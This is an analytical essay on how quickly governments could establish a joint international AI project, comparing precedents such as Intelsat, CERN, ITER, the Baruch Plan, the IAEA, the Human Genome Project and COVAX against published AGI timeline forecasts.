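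The US has backed out of sharing technology with military uses before. In the early 1970s European governments hoped to build a "space tug" that would carry satellites from the Space Shuttle to higher orbits. According to Logsdon, NASA dropped the idea for four reasons. European industry was five to ten years behind, so the US might lose more than it gained from joint development. NASA also didn't want the Shuttle to depend on foreign parts, it considered the tug's liquid fuel unsafe, and the tug would have carried secret national security satellites. Apart from the fuel, an American official could raise the same objections to sharing a frontier AI model. Europe ended up building Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the Shuttle's cargo bay, which was useful but much less sensitive.

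The three projects also had little or no commercial competition when they began. CERN raced Brookhaven and overtook it, but Brookhaven was a public laboratory that shared its best idea. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a new laboratory would find it harder to overtake them.

ITER now has commercial rivals. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 45 companies developing fusion energy. In an industry survey it cites, 70% of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, about four years before ITER plans to use its full fuel. These companies need investors, so they have a reason to sound optimistic. Even so, some researchers think private efforts will reach many of ITER's technical milestones first. It took decades for private companies to become serious competitors in fusion, whereas a joint AI project would have such competitors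 from its first day.

These three projects probably make governments look quicker than they are, because all three survived. ITER had a predecessor called INTOR, which grew out of a 1973 agreement between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Its teams met in Vienna a few times a year, but according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*, they never produced an actual design.

Individual countries can also miss the chance to join a project that goes ahead. In 1969 NASA invited Japan to take part in its plans for after the Moon landings. Japan was only just creating a general space agency and took a long time to decide. By the time its government agreed on an answer, NASA had changed its plans so much that there was nothing left for Japan to join.

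## How was Intelsat agreed in two years?

CERN's provisional council could start quickly because it did little more than plan. Intelsat also began under temporary terms, but these covered the ownership and operation of a satellite system that its founders expected to cost $200 million. Governments signed the terms in August 1964, two years after the US Congress passed the law that started the project, and the first satellite reached orbit less than eight months later. That makes Intelsat the most encouraging precedent for a quick AI project, but it was an unusually easy case because the US already had the technology and an American company had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed.

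### From Kennedy's promise to a global network

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international phone calls from the US, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite system. The news surprised the government, which had no policy for such a proposal, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth the following April. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global communications satellite system. Kennedy promised both in a speech to Congress on 25 May 1961.

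His officials then argued over who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted a private company, because it feared legislation would take longer. The State Department preferred public ownership, partly so that it could negotiate with other governments itself. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise. It created a private company, Comsat, whose shares were split equally between telecommunications companies and the public. The president could appoint three of its 15 directors.

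The Act required Comsat to work with other countries but didn't specify how. For about a year, William Gilbert Carter was the only State Department official working full-time on the subject. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), he recalled that "there really was no plan at all". Britain and Canada asked for talks within weeks, and some of his colleagues wanted to refuse because they didn't know what to say.

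The talks went ahead in October 1962 but led to no agreement in 1963. Comsat was still organising itself, and European governments met three times to discuss whether and how to join. The Americans and Europeans held their first major joint meeting in Rome in February 1964. Formal negotiations began only in June, although Carter admitted that the earlier "exploratory" talks had effectively been negotiations. Governments signed the interim agreement on 20 August.

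The agreement took effect the day it opened for signature, because only two governments had to sign without reservation. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists later approvals by France in January 1965, Italy in March and Switzerland in May, a month after the system's first satellite, Early Bird, had gone into orbit. Governments that needed more time could apply the terms provisionally.

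Early Bird began commercial service that summer, according to the European Space Agency. The rest of the programme was slower. The interim agreement set a target of global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat didn't achieve it until July 1969. Members also hoped to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but missed that date by three years.

### Why the deal was quick

In their Forethought study, Hadshar and MacAskill give three reasons for the speed. The US badly wanted a deal, few parties had to agree to it, and the interim terms let them put off their worst disputes.

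The US was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, so a global network offered a quick victory. Carter also attributed the urgency to rivalry with the Soviet Union. Intelsat faced a commercial deadline too, because companies planned to expand transatlantic cable capacity greatly by 1966, which might have left it with too few customers. The US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables wherever either would work.

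AT&T's own satellite plans were a bigger threat. The company wanted to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so each ground station would need one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next, and preferably a spare. Only busy routes, such as those between the US and Europe, could justify the expense. But the US government wanted to reach developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. Geostationary satellites suited that aim better because they orbit at the same rate as the Earth turns. They stay above the same spot, so much simpler ground stations can use them.

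Forethought thinks AT&T's network would probably have been the fastest route to an international system, though not a global one. The US government pre-empted it by giving the job to Comsat, in which AT&T could be only one shareholder among many. The choice of satellite was still unsettled, because Comsat had raised its money with a medium-altitude system in mind. AT&T also argued that the signal delay from a geostationary satellite would make phone calls unacceptable.

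American officials tested this at a radio conference in Geneva in autumn 1963. Delegates phoned their UN ambassadors in New York through an experimental geostationary satellite, with a Navy ship off Spain as the ground station, and the calls were clear. Carter believed the demonstration decided the matter, though he helped arrange it and may overrate its importance. Whalen gives several reasons why Comsat rejected the medium-altitude design, including cost.

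Forethought adds that the US military wanted geostationary satellites. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) and the documents published with it suggest that the military did not, at least by 1964. In May of that year, a congressman who had held hearings on the subject wrote that the Pentagon had planned a medium-altitude system and that a geostationary one wouldn't meet its specifications. The political reasons for pre-empting AT&T are better supported than the military one.

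The US limited the number of parties by keeping the negotiations out of the UN, a decision it made within a month of the Act. It expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand one vote each. Carter thought a UN forum would turn into "a debating society". The US negotiated with European governments and Canada, and insisted on adding Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe.

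The Europeans helped keep the talks small. Comsat wanted to deal with them one by one, and in March 1964 the American side proposed bilateral sessions. According to State Department records, the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Comsat gave way, so one European negotiator spoke for a conference of 22 governments.

In February 1964, the Soviet Union accepted an American offer of talks. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June, when the negotiations with allies would be too far along for Soviet participation to pose much risk. The Soviet delegates objected to American majority control, and the allies signed the agreement two months later without them. A US-led AI coalition could treat China the same way, although China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

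The interim terms made the deal acceptable to European governments, which feared permanent domination by American technology. Both sides expected the American lead to narrow. The State Department's paper for the Rome meeting says that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. The US therefore agreed to renegotiate later in return for control at the start.

Carter also attributes the speed to the negotiators writing two agreements side by side, which Forethought doesn't mention. Governments signed one on political principles, and Comsat and its foreign counterparts, mostly state telephone authorities, signed the other on money and operations. Diplomats and telephone engineers distrusted each other on both sides of the Atlantic, and Carter thought a single text might have led to "major explosions". An AI project that involves both ministries and companies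 could easily copy this two-agreement structure.

### How the voting worked

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on how much international telephone traffic it was likely to send by satellite. Forethought gives the initial US share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0%. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the other European members 9.9% between them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

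New members could dilute these shares, but all newcomers combined could hold at most 17% of the votes. The founders would keep at least 83% of their original votes, so the US share could fall from 61.0% to no lower than 50.6%, close to the 50.5% minimum that Forethought gives. A starting share of 60.1% would have let the US fall just below half, so the treaty's figure of 61.0% must be the right one.

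A permanent majority let the US veto any decision, but the US still needed votes from other members to pass important ones.

| Decision | Votes needed besides those of the US | Who could supply them in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | None, though members with 8.5% had to attend | Any members with 8.5% between them |
| Fourteen important matters, including satellite type, budgets, large contracts and charges | 12.5% | Britain and France (14.5%); or Canada, Australia, Japan and West Germany (14.6%) |
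| Some of those matters, after 60 days without a decision | 8.5% | Canada, Australia and Japan (exactly 8.5%) |

Suppose the US wanted to place a large satellite contract and all the Europeans objected. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 points needed, so the contract would stall. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5, and those three could approve the contract with the US, so Europe could delay the first satellites but not stop them. The requirement fell only for decisions needed to get the early system running, such as budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite for global coverage. On other important matters, including the price of using a satellite, a united Europe kept its veto.

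Voting shares changed a little as countries joined. If newcomers had reached their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had only about 7.1% and needed another ally. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States demanded weighted voting, and Britain too looked to the International Monetary Fund, where large contributors have more votes, as a model, according to *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015). Western Europe also did better under weighted voting than it would have under one vote per country. An AI project could copy the voting rule, and MacAskill has since proposed a design based on it, but the project's members would first need to agree on what to count when allocating votes. Intelsat's members already had a measure in telephone traffic. An AI project could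 count several things, such as money, chips or expected use, and each would favour different countries.

### What each side got

The allies got satellite service, a return on their investment and a say in decisions. They also risked little. Britain's share of the expected $200 million cost was $16.8 million, no member had to pay towards any overrun, and any government could leave on three months' notice.

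Members got less technology than Forethought's summary implies. The summary lists free access to all inventions and technical data, but under the UK Treaty Series text, members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free only to make equipment for Intelsat. The rule did not cover rockets or contracts that Comsat had already placed. For those earlier contracts, Comsat promised only its "best efforts" to get the inventions shared.

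Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and it spread contracts among members only when bids were comparable, whereas ITER's members divided up the manufacturing. This rule favoured American companies, which had most of the experience, but it meant Intelsat didn't have to assemble a satellite from parts divided among a dozen countries for political reasons.

The US kept its partners dependent for as long as it could. France and West Germany had no suitable rocket, so in 1968 the directors of Symphonie, their joint communications satellite project, asked NASA to launch two satellites. NASA refused because US policy was to assist only the single global system, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

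Renegotiation began the next year. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the US, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". France wanted to reduce Intelsat to a coordinator of three regional systems, according to a US memo in the National Archives. The US wanted to keep the ban on regional systems. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and under the final terms the US gave up a lot:

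- Its votes could not exceed 40%, however much it used the system.
- Comsat lost the management of Intelsat, after a transition that ended in 1979.
- Members could set up separate systems if they followed an agreed procedure.
- An assembly gave every country one vote, though a board with weighted votes still ran the system day to day.

Carter thought the US could have avoided some of this trouble. In 1964 the Europeans asked for a regular meeting where each country would have an equal voice, mainly as a place to air frustrations, but Comsat's Leo Welch refused.

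### Would the same method work for AI?

Intelsat began operating soon after it legally existed because its first satellite, Early Bird, was already on order. Martin Votaw, a Comsat engineer, started work on the satellite in August 1963, a year before the signing, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Martin Votaw* (1984). An AI project could do the same only if it started with a leading company's models and staff. The precedent therefore helps a US-led project much more than a European one.

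The US government would also find it harder to repeat its 1962 role. At that time it had a monopoly on American rockets, and AT&T needed the FCC's permission to launch and had only experimental satellites. AI companies don't depend on the government in this way, and they already have huge numbers of customers. To turn one of them into a new Comsat, a government would have to buy it out, offer it a very good deal or force it to take part, and any of these could take longer than agreeing the treaty. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to security, but doesn't predict when. The US would also have to want a joint project, and at least one critic of the Intelsat model objects that American foreign policy has changed since the 1960s.

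AI's military value would slow a deal further. In 1964 the Pentagon considered sharing Comsat's satellites, and European officials called the idea a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military. Armed forces ended up with separate satellites, which removed the problem, but military AI would be much harder to separate from civilian AI.

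Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those governments already trust each other with secrets, so they could probably agree quickly. But the group excludes the Netherlands and Taiwan, which the US needs for chips. Forethought also suggests giving founders full access to the technology and later members less, in which case the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would presumably want to be founders.

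Relying on allies for chips gives the US more reason to make a deal, but it also lets those allies hold out for better terms. Forethought thinks the Intelsat talks went fast partly because Europe was so weak. Carter's account suggests that Europe was stronger than it looked. Comsat sold $200 million of shares so that it could claim not to need anyone else's money, which Carter called partly a negotiating ploy. The system needed European phone traffic to cover its costs, because transatlantic calls had to be connected at both ends. The US and Europe still agreed quickly, so mutual dependence doesn't rule out a quick deal, although Europe knew it couldn't launch a rival system for years.

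The size of the benefits could speed up a deal. If AGI is worth as much as Forethought expects, even a small share on terms that favour the US would be worth having. But the cost would also be higher. Britain's 8.4% share of a $1 trillion training run would be $84 billion, about 500 times its Intelsat commitment in today's money, so any finance minister would be more careful about signing.

Overall, the differences would probably make an AI agreement slower to reach than Intelsat's. Even at Intelsat's pace, a project that Congress approved now would not have signed terms until December 2028, about when Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers.

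A more basic problem with the interim method is that temporary terms can last for years. Intelsat's lasted eight and a half, because they stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. The US could let the talks drag on because delay kept it in charge, and Europe could wait because it was catching up. But an AI leader whose advantage kept growing would have little reason to honour a promise to share power later. Allies who accept interim terms for an AI project should therefore get the votes and access they care about most at the start.

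## What happened when a rival effort moved first?

The US government set up Intelsat before AT&T could build its own satellite network. Other joint efforts have faced rivals that had already started or could outspend them. Of the three below, only the Human Genome Project, which had started eight years before its rival, kept pace.

| Joint effort | Rival effort | Who started first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
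| Atomic Development Authority, proposed June 1946 | American and Soviet bomb programmes | The rivals: the US by over four years, the USSR by ten months | Never created |
| Human Genome Project, begun 1990 | Celera, announced May 1998 | The joint project, by about eight years | Both announced drafts in June 2000 |
| COVAX, launched April 2020 | Rich states' own vaccine contracts | Almost simultaneous | COVAX delivered about half its 2021 target on time |

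### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Only the US had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that only this authority be allowed to research atomic explosives. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise a secret bomb project. The authority would therefore have been both a laboratory and a regulator, like the joint project in AI proposals that would give such a project a monopoly.

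Baruch took most of this from a March report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading expert. He mainly added swift penalties for states that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators.

The US would give up its advantages last:

1. During the talks, it would disclose only what other delegates needed to understand the proposal.
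2. After states ratified the treaty, the new authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. The authority would take over dangerous plants in stages, and the US would release more information as each stage required it.
4. Once controls and penalties were working, the US would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the rest of its know-how.

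Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium at the second step, while the US could keep making bombs until the fourth. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages: the US didn't know how far their research had got or how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the US decided whether to continue (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

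The Acheson committee had been open about this advantage. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that atomic plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition. If the plan broke down halfway, the US would still be ahead in atomic weapons.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a newspaper report from that June, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. International checks would come later, and the veto would stay. Since the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, the US would have disarmed alone and then had to trust that nobody else was building any.

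Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The majority was of little use because the proposals still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

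### Did the plan run out of time?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan for a central atomic authority, and talks on the plan had reached deadlock 32 months before the Soviet test. These dates don't fit well with the argument of a June 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, that the test effectively ended the chance to create such an authority.

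Stalin took the negotiations seriously as politics. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, worked on the wording of Soviet proposals. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

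American support was weak too. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The US was sending its soldiers home, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

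Oppenheimer put more of the blame on American tactics. He called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*) and thought the US should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on the UN. Baruch made agreement harder by insisting that the veto not apply to atomic matters. Acheson and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, since a serious violation would wreck the agreement and leave the other states free to respond however they liked, including by war.

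Even with better diplomacy, the US and the Soviet Union would have faced the problem of who should go first. Because only the US had bombs, either order put one side at risk. If the US disarmed first, it would lose its protection before it could check on the Soviets. If inspections came first, they would reveal where the Soviet plants were, and the US could bomb those plants. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier between two equally armed powers. The American lead was therefore an obstacle in itself, and a country well ahead in AI would face a similar problem. Its government would want to inspect foreign data centres before sharing its best models, while its rivals would want the models before allowing inspections.

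Distrust therefore explains the failure better than lack of time. But the US also thought it had much more time than it did, which gave it less reason to compromise. In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, but the Acheson committee expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

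American intelligence did no better. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium. They had better evidence from an informant at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported in January 1947 that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole US produced only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied a large programme. The analysts decided that the programme couldn't be that large because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough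 uranium for it.

They also based their estimates on how long the American project had taken. But Soviet scientists had help from spies, captured Germans and published American information, and they knew a bomb could work. Companies trying to catch up in AI also know that what they're attempting can be done, so a leader that judges its lead by how long its own work took will probably overestimate it.

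Even if the Soviet Union had been trusting, Baruch's plan might have taken effect too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much less ambitious body, took three years and nearly eight months to go from an American president's speech to a treaty in force. At that pace, Baruch's authority would have begun in February 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The two governments could have agreed to pause their programmes in the meantime, but Baruch's plan did not require the US to do so.

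### What the IAEA could still do

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA on 8 December 1953. A conference approved its statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page. By then the US, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear bombs.

Eisenhower had four tasks in mind for the IAEA. In *Looking back*, David Fischer concludes that by 1957 none of them looked likely to be carried out soon. Fischer worked for the commission that prepared the agency and then for the agency itself, so he had no obvious reason to belittle it.

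| Intended task | Position in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Take in American and Soviet nuclear material until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow | Clearly unworkable |
| Share out scarce material for power stations | Material was plentiful, and competitive nuclear power was still far off |
| Check that countries used the material peacefully | No inspection system and nothing to inspect; the US checked its own exports |
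| Act as the world's clearing house for secret nuclear knowledge | A UN conference in 1955 had already made most of it public |

Delay hurt each task differently. The first task became harder every year as nuclear arsenals grew. The US had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, but by 1959 the world's arsenals held more than 10,000 weapons, and neither superpower would hand over enough material to matter. The second task depended on a shortage that had ended. Summerscales notes that Baruch's idea of controlling the mines had failed for the same reason, since uranium was more common than people had thought. Others took on the last two tasks while the agency was still being negotiated.

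The new agency survived by doing work its statute didn't mention, such as giving technical assistance to poorer countries and promoting medical and industrial uses of radiation. Its first inspection was in 1962, at a reactor in Norway. Its prospects improved when American and Soviet views on inspection began to converge in 1963, and by 1987 it had inspection agreements with 96 states.

The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for an AI inspection agency, if its supporters are willing to wait, but a poor one for a joint laboratory that starts late and is meant to take the lead eventually. The agency did open laboratories, but they never came near the forefront of weapons research, where Baruch had thought an international agency needed to be. Its main role became inspecting countries' reactors. Some of those countries also misused the help they received. According to Summerscales, several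 countries, including India and Pakistan, built weapons after receiving peaceful nuclear assistance.

### How the Human Genome Project kept up with Celera

The Human Genome Project shows that a joint effort can survive a faster private rival. Public laboratories in several countries, led by the US and Britain, had been working since 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a private venture, soon named Celera, announced that it would produce a version four years sooner.

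The public scientists insisted that they weren't in a race. They argued that the company's method might not work, and that at best it would produce a rough draft with many holes. Within months, they promised a rough draft of their own. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports the new plan, and Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* describes how it changed again less than six months later.

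| Schedule | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before Celera | None promised | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| Early 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Actual | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The project gained speed partly by accepting lower quality at first. NHGRI, the US genome research institute that helped lead the project, defined the working draft as covering about 90% of the genome, with some gaps and ambiguities. The finished sequence was supposed to have no gaps and be 99.99% accurate. Sponsors also moved from pilot to full-scale sequencing and made new awards of more than $80 million.

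People disagree about how much of this was due to Celera. The project's leaders credited efficient sequencing in the last year of the pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race. The leaders' explanation has some support, because the project had also revised its first five-year plan in 1993 after unexpectedly fast progress, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. But the first date promised for the draft was close to Celera's own deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

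The consortium changed its schedule much more than its data policy. Since 1996 its members had followed an agreement, made in Bermuda, to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours, and they kept releasing their data in free databases during the contest. Celera kept its data private, and in April 2000 The Washington Times (2000) reported that the company would release nothing until it had completed its map, which it expected by the end of the year.

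The public consortium published its sequence data, which made it harder for Celera to charge for the same sequences. But publishing also helped Celera, which used the consortium's data in its own assembly, while the consortium couldn't see Celera's data.

The contest ended with a political settlement. With a presidential election approaching, the White House pressed the public project's leaders to settle their differences with Celera, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The two sides announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* called the race a "dead heat". Both published their results in February 2001. The public project completed its sequence in April 2003, two years earlier than it had planned before Celera appeared.

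A new AI project couldn't easily repeat this. When Celera appeared, the consortium already had laboratories, trained staff and eight years of experience, and its sponsors could change a deadline without negotiating a treaty. The genome was also a fixed target, unlike the AI frontier, so a laboratory that finished sequencing it six months after Celera would still have reached the goal. And the consortium competed most effectively by giving its results away, which a frontier AI project couldn't safely do.

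The genome case is more encouraging for a joint project with a fixed public purpose, such as building a medical dataset or a set of safety tests. A company may finish first, but a public version can still be worth having, and competition may speed up the public project.

### Why COVAX got its vaccines late

COVAX was a scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines jointly and sharing them among countries. It grew out of a partnership that the World Health Organization (WHO) and others launched in April 2020, six weeks after the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO ran COVAX with the vaccine alliance Gavi and with CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. Countries would pool their money to back several vaccines at once, in case some failed, and would initially receive doses in proportion to their populations. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most vulnerable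 fifth of people in participating countries.

COVAX was set up very quickly for an international scheme. By late September 2020, 156 countries and territories had joined. The first shipment, of 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, ten months after the launch. CERN's founders took longer than that just to sign their provisional agreement.

Rich states were still faster. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020 and had given about 18 million people a first dose by the day Ghana's shipment landed. Britain and the US had each agreed to buy AstraZeneca's vaccine in May 2020. COVAX's partners followed only a few weeks later, with a deal in early June for 300 million doses. The delay was much longer with Pfizer's vaccine. The US ordered 100 million doses in July 2020, and COVAX ordered up to 40 million the following January.

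Money explains much of this gap. A rich government could commit billions to vaccines that might never work, whereas COVAX had to raise donations for its poorer members before it could order on their behalf. By mid-November 2020, governments and other buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion vaccine doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that just over half would go to high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people. Several of those countries, including Britain and Canada, had also joined COVAX. Members could keep their own contracts, so these countries were competing with the scheme for the same vaccines.

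COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, for its early supply. Most of that supply stopped in March 2021, when the Indian government restricted exports as infections surged in India. COVAX had delivered about half of its target of 2 billion doses by the deadline at the end of 2021, and it passed one billion on 15 January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the deadline, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

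Rich states' contracts delayed COVAX, but its doses still saved many lives, because unvaccinated people can benefit from a late dose. Some poor countries would have waited even longer without the scheme. A late AI project could similarly be useful if it gave poorer countries access to good models, but one meant to influence how the first very powerful systems are built would be too late, because developers would already have made those decisions.

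COVAX's difficulties are particularly relevant to a joint AI project that plans to save time by renting chips. Members that kept their own national AI programmes would bid against the project for chips, as would companies. And the government of the country hosting the chips could cut off foreign users in an emergency, as India did with vaccines.

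## Which kinds of project fit inside which forecasts?

If governments committed to a joint AI project in January 2027 and moved as fast as the founders of CERN or Intelsat, they could have a temporary agreement between early 2028 and spring 2030, or a full treaty in force by late 2031. That would be soon enough for someone who expects advanced AI in the late 2030s, but mostly too late for someone who expects it by 2029. The table shows when each kind of project would reach its milestone and the probability each forecaster gives that the AI they are forecasting won't exist by then.

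| Kind of project | Earlier pace | Date | AI Futures Project | Metaculus | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary planning body | CERN, first pledge to provisional terms (14 months) | March 2028 | Under 35–65% | Over 75% | Over 80% |
| Interim operating agreement | Intelsat, enabling law to signature (24 months) | January 2029 | Lower | About 75% | About 80% |
| Interim operating agreement | Intelsat, Kennedy's promise to signature (39 months) | April 2030 | Lower | About 67% | Over 50% |
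| Full treaty in force | CERN, proposal to entry into force (57 months) | October 2031 | Lower | About 58% | Over 50% |
| Full treaty in force | ITER, Gorbachev's proposal to entry into force (263 months) | December 2048 | Lower | Under 50% | Under 50% |

Averaging across a row would be a mistake because the forecasts concern different events. Even within Erdil's column, the first two figures are for an intelligence explosion and the others are for full automation. Metaculus gives probabilities only for 2029 and 2033, so the 67% and 58% are calculated by assuming that the probability rises evenly between those years.

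Hassabis's forecast runs from October 2028 to October 2029, so only the planning body would clearly be ready before then. Legg's forecast leaves at most a 35% chance that even the planning body would be ready in time, but he is forecasting minimal AGI, which may not be the deadline. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes an earlier interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Even the slower Intelsat pace would produce an interim agreement before then.

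### A rule and an illustration

A project is ready in time if its starting delay plus its set-up time is shorter than the time to the deadline. The starting delay is the time governments take to make their first commitment, which is assumed to be almost zero in the table.

Nobody knows these durations in advance, but a simple model shows how they interact. Suppose the project has the same chance of being ready in any given month, however long governments have been working on it, and the deadline behaves likewise. Statisticians call these exponential waiting times. If the average set-up time is S years, the project finishes at a rate of 1/S per year, and a deadline that is T years away on average arrives at a rate of 1/T. The chance that the project comes first is its share of the combined rate:

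(1/S) ÷ (1/S + 1/T) = T/(T + S)

With T at four years, a project has a 67% chance of arriving in time if it takes two years on average, 50% if it takes four, and 33% if it takes eight. These figures are only illustrative.

Switching from the AI Futures Project's forecast to Erdil's raises a project's chance of being set up in time more than halving the set-up time from four years to two does. Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 implies an average wait (T) of about nine years, which would give the two-year project an 82% chance. The AI Futures Project's range implies a T of 1 to 2.3 years, which would lower the chance to 32–54%.

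Delay before the first commitment also lowers a project's chance of meeting the deadline. If T is four years and governments spend one more year deciding whether to start, there is a 22% chance that the deadline passes before they start. The two-year project's chance of meeting it falls from 67% to 52%.

### How long do treaties usually take?

The famous projects are a small sample, but economists and political scientists have timed many more negotiations, mostly over trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements and found an average of 28 months between the announcement of talks and a deal. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, found an average of 30 months to signature and a median of 21. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took nearly 14 years.

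The exponential model fits these negotiations surprisingly well, since a wait that averages 30 months should have a median of about 21 months. It fits the deadline less well, because under the model someone who expects AGI in four years and is still waiting in 2030 would expect it to take another four years, whatever AI companies had achieved in the meantime.

Larger and more varied groups take longer to agree. Moser and Rose's estimates imply that doubling the number of countries cuts the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halves it. Seven governments from one region would therefore be about 45% as likely as two to finish in any given month. A coalition of the US, Europe and Japan would also be slowed by spanning more than one region, which is a reason to expect a purely European project to agree sooner.

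Global trade talks show a similar pattern. In 1947, 23 countries finished a round in six months, whereas the 123 in the Uruguay Round took 91 months. But the number of countries can't fully explain the difference, because 38 countries finished the Torquay Round in seven months, while 26 later took 22 months to finish the Dillon Round. Harder subjects probably slowed the later talks too.

An AI project would raise many new subjects at once. Lechner and Wüthrich found that democracies usually negotiate trade deals faster than autocracies, but this advantage disappears once a deal requires new commitments on about 19% or more of the provisions they measured. Talks also took roughly 64% longer when at least one country was signing its first trade agreement. Every member of a frontier AI project would be signing its first agreement of that kind, so negotiations would probably take longer than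 the average for trade deals.

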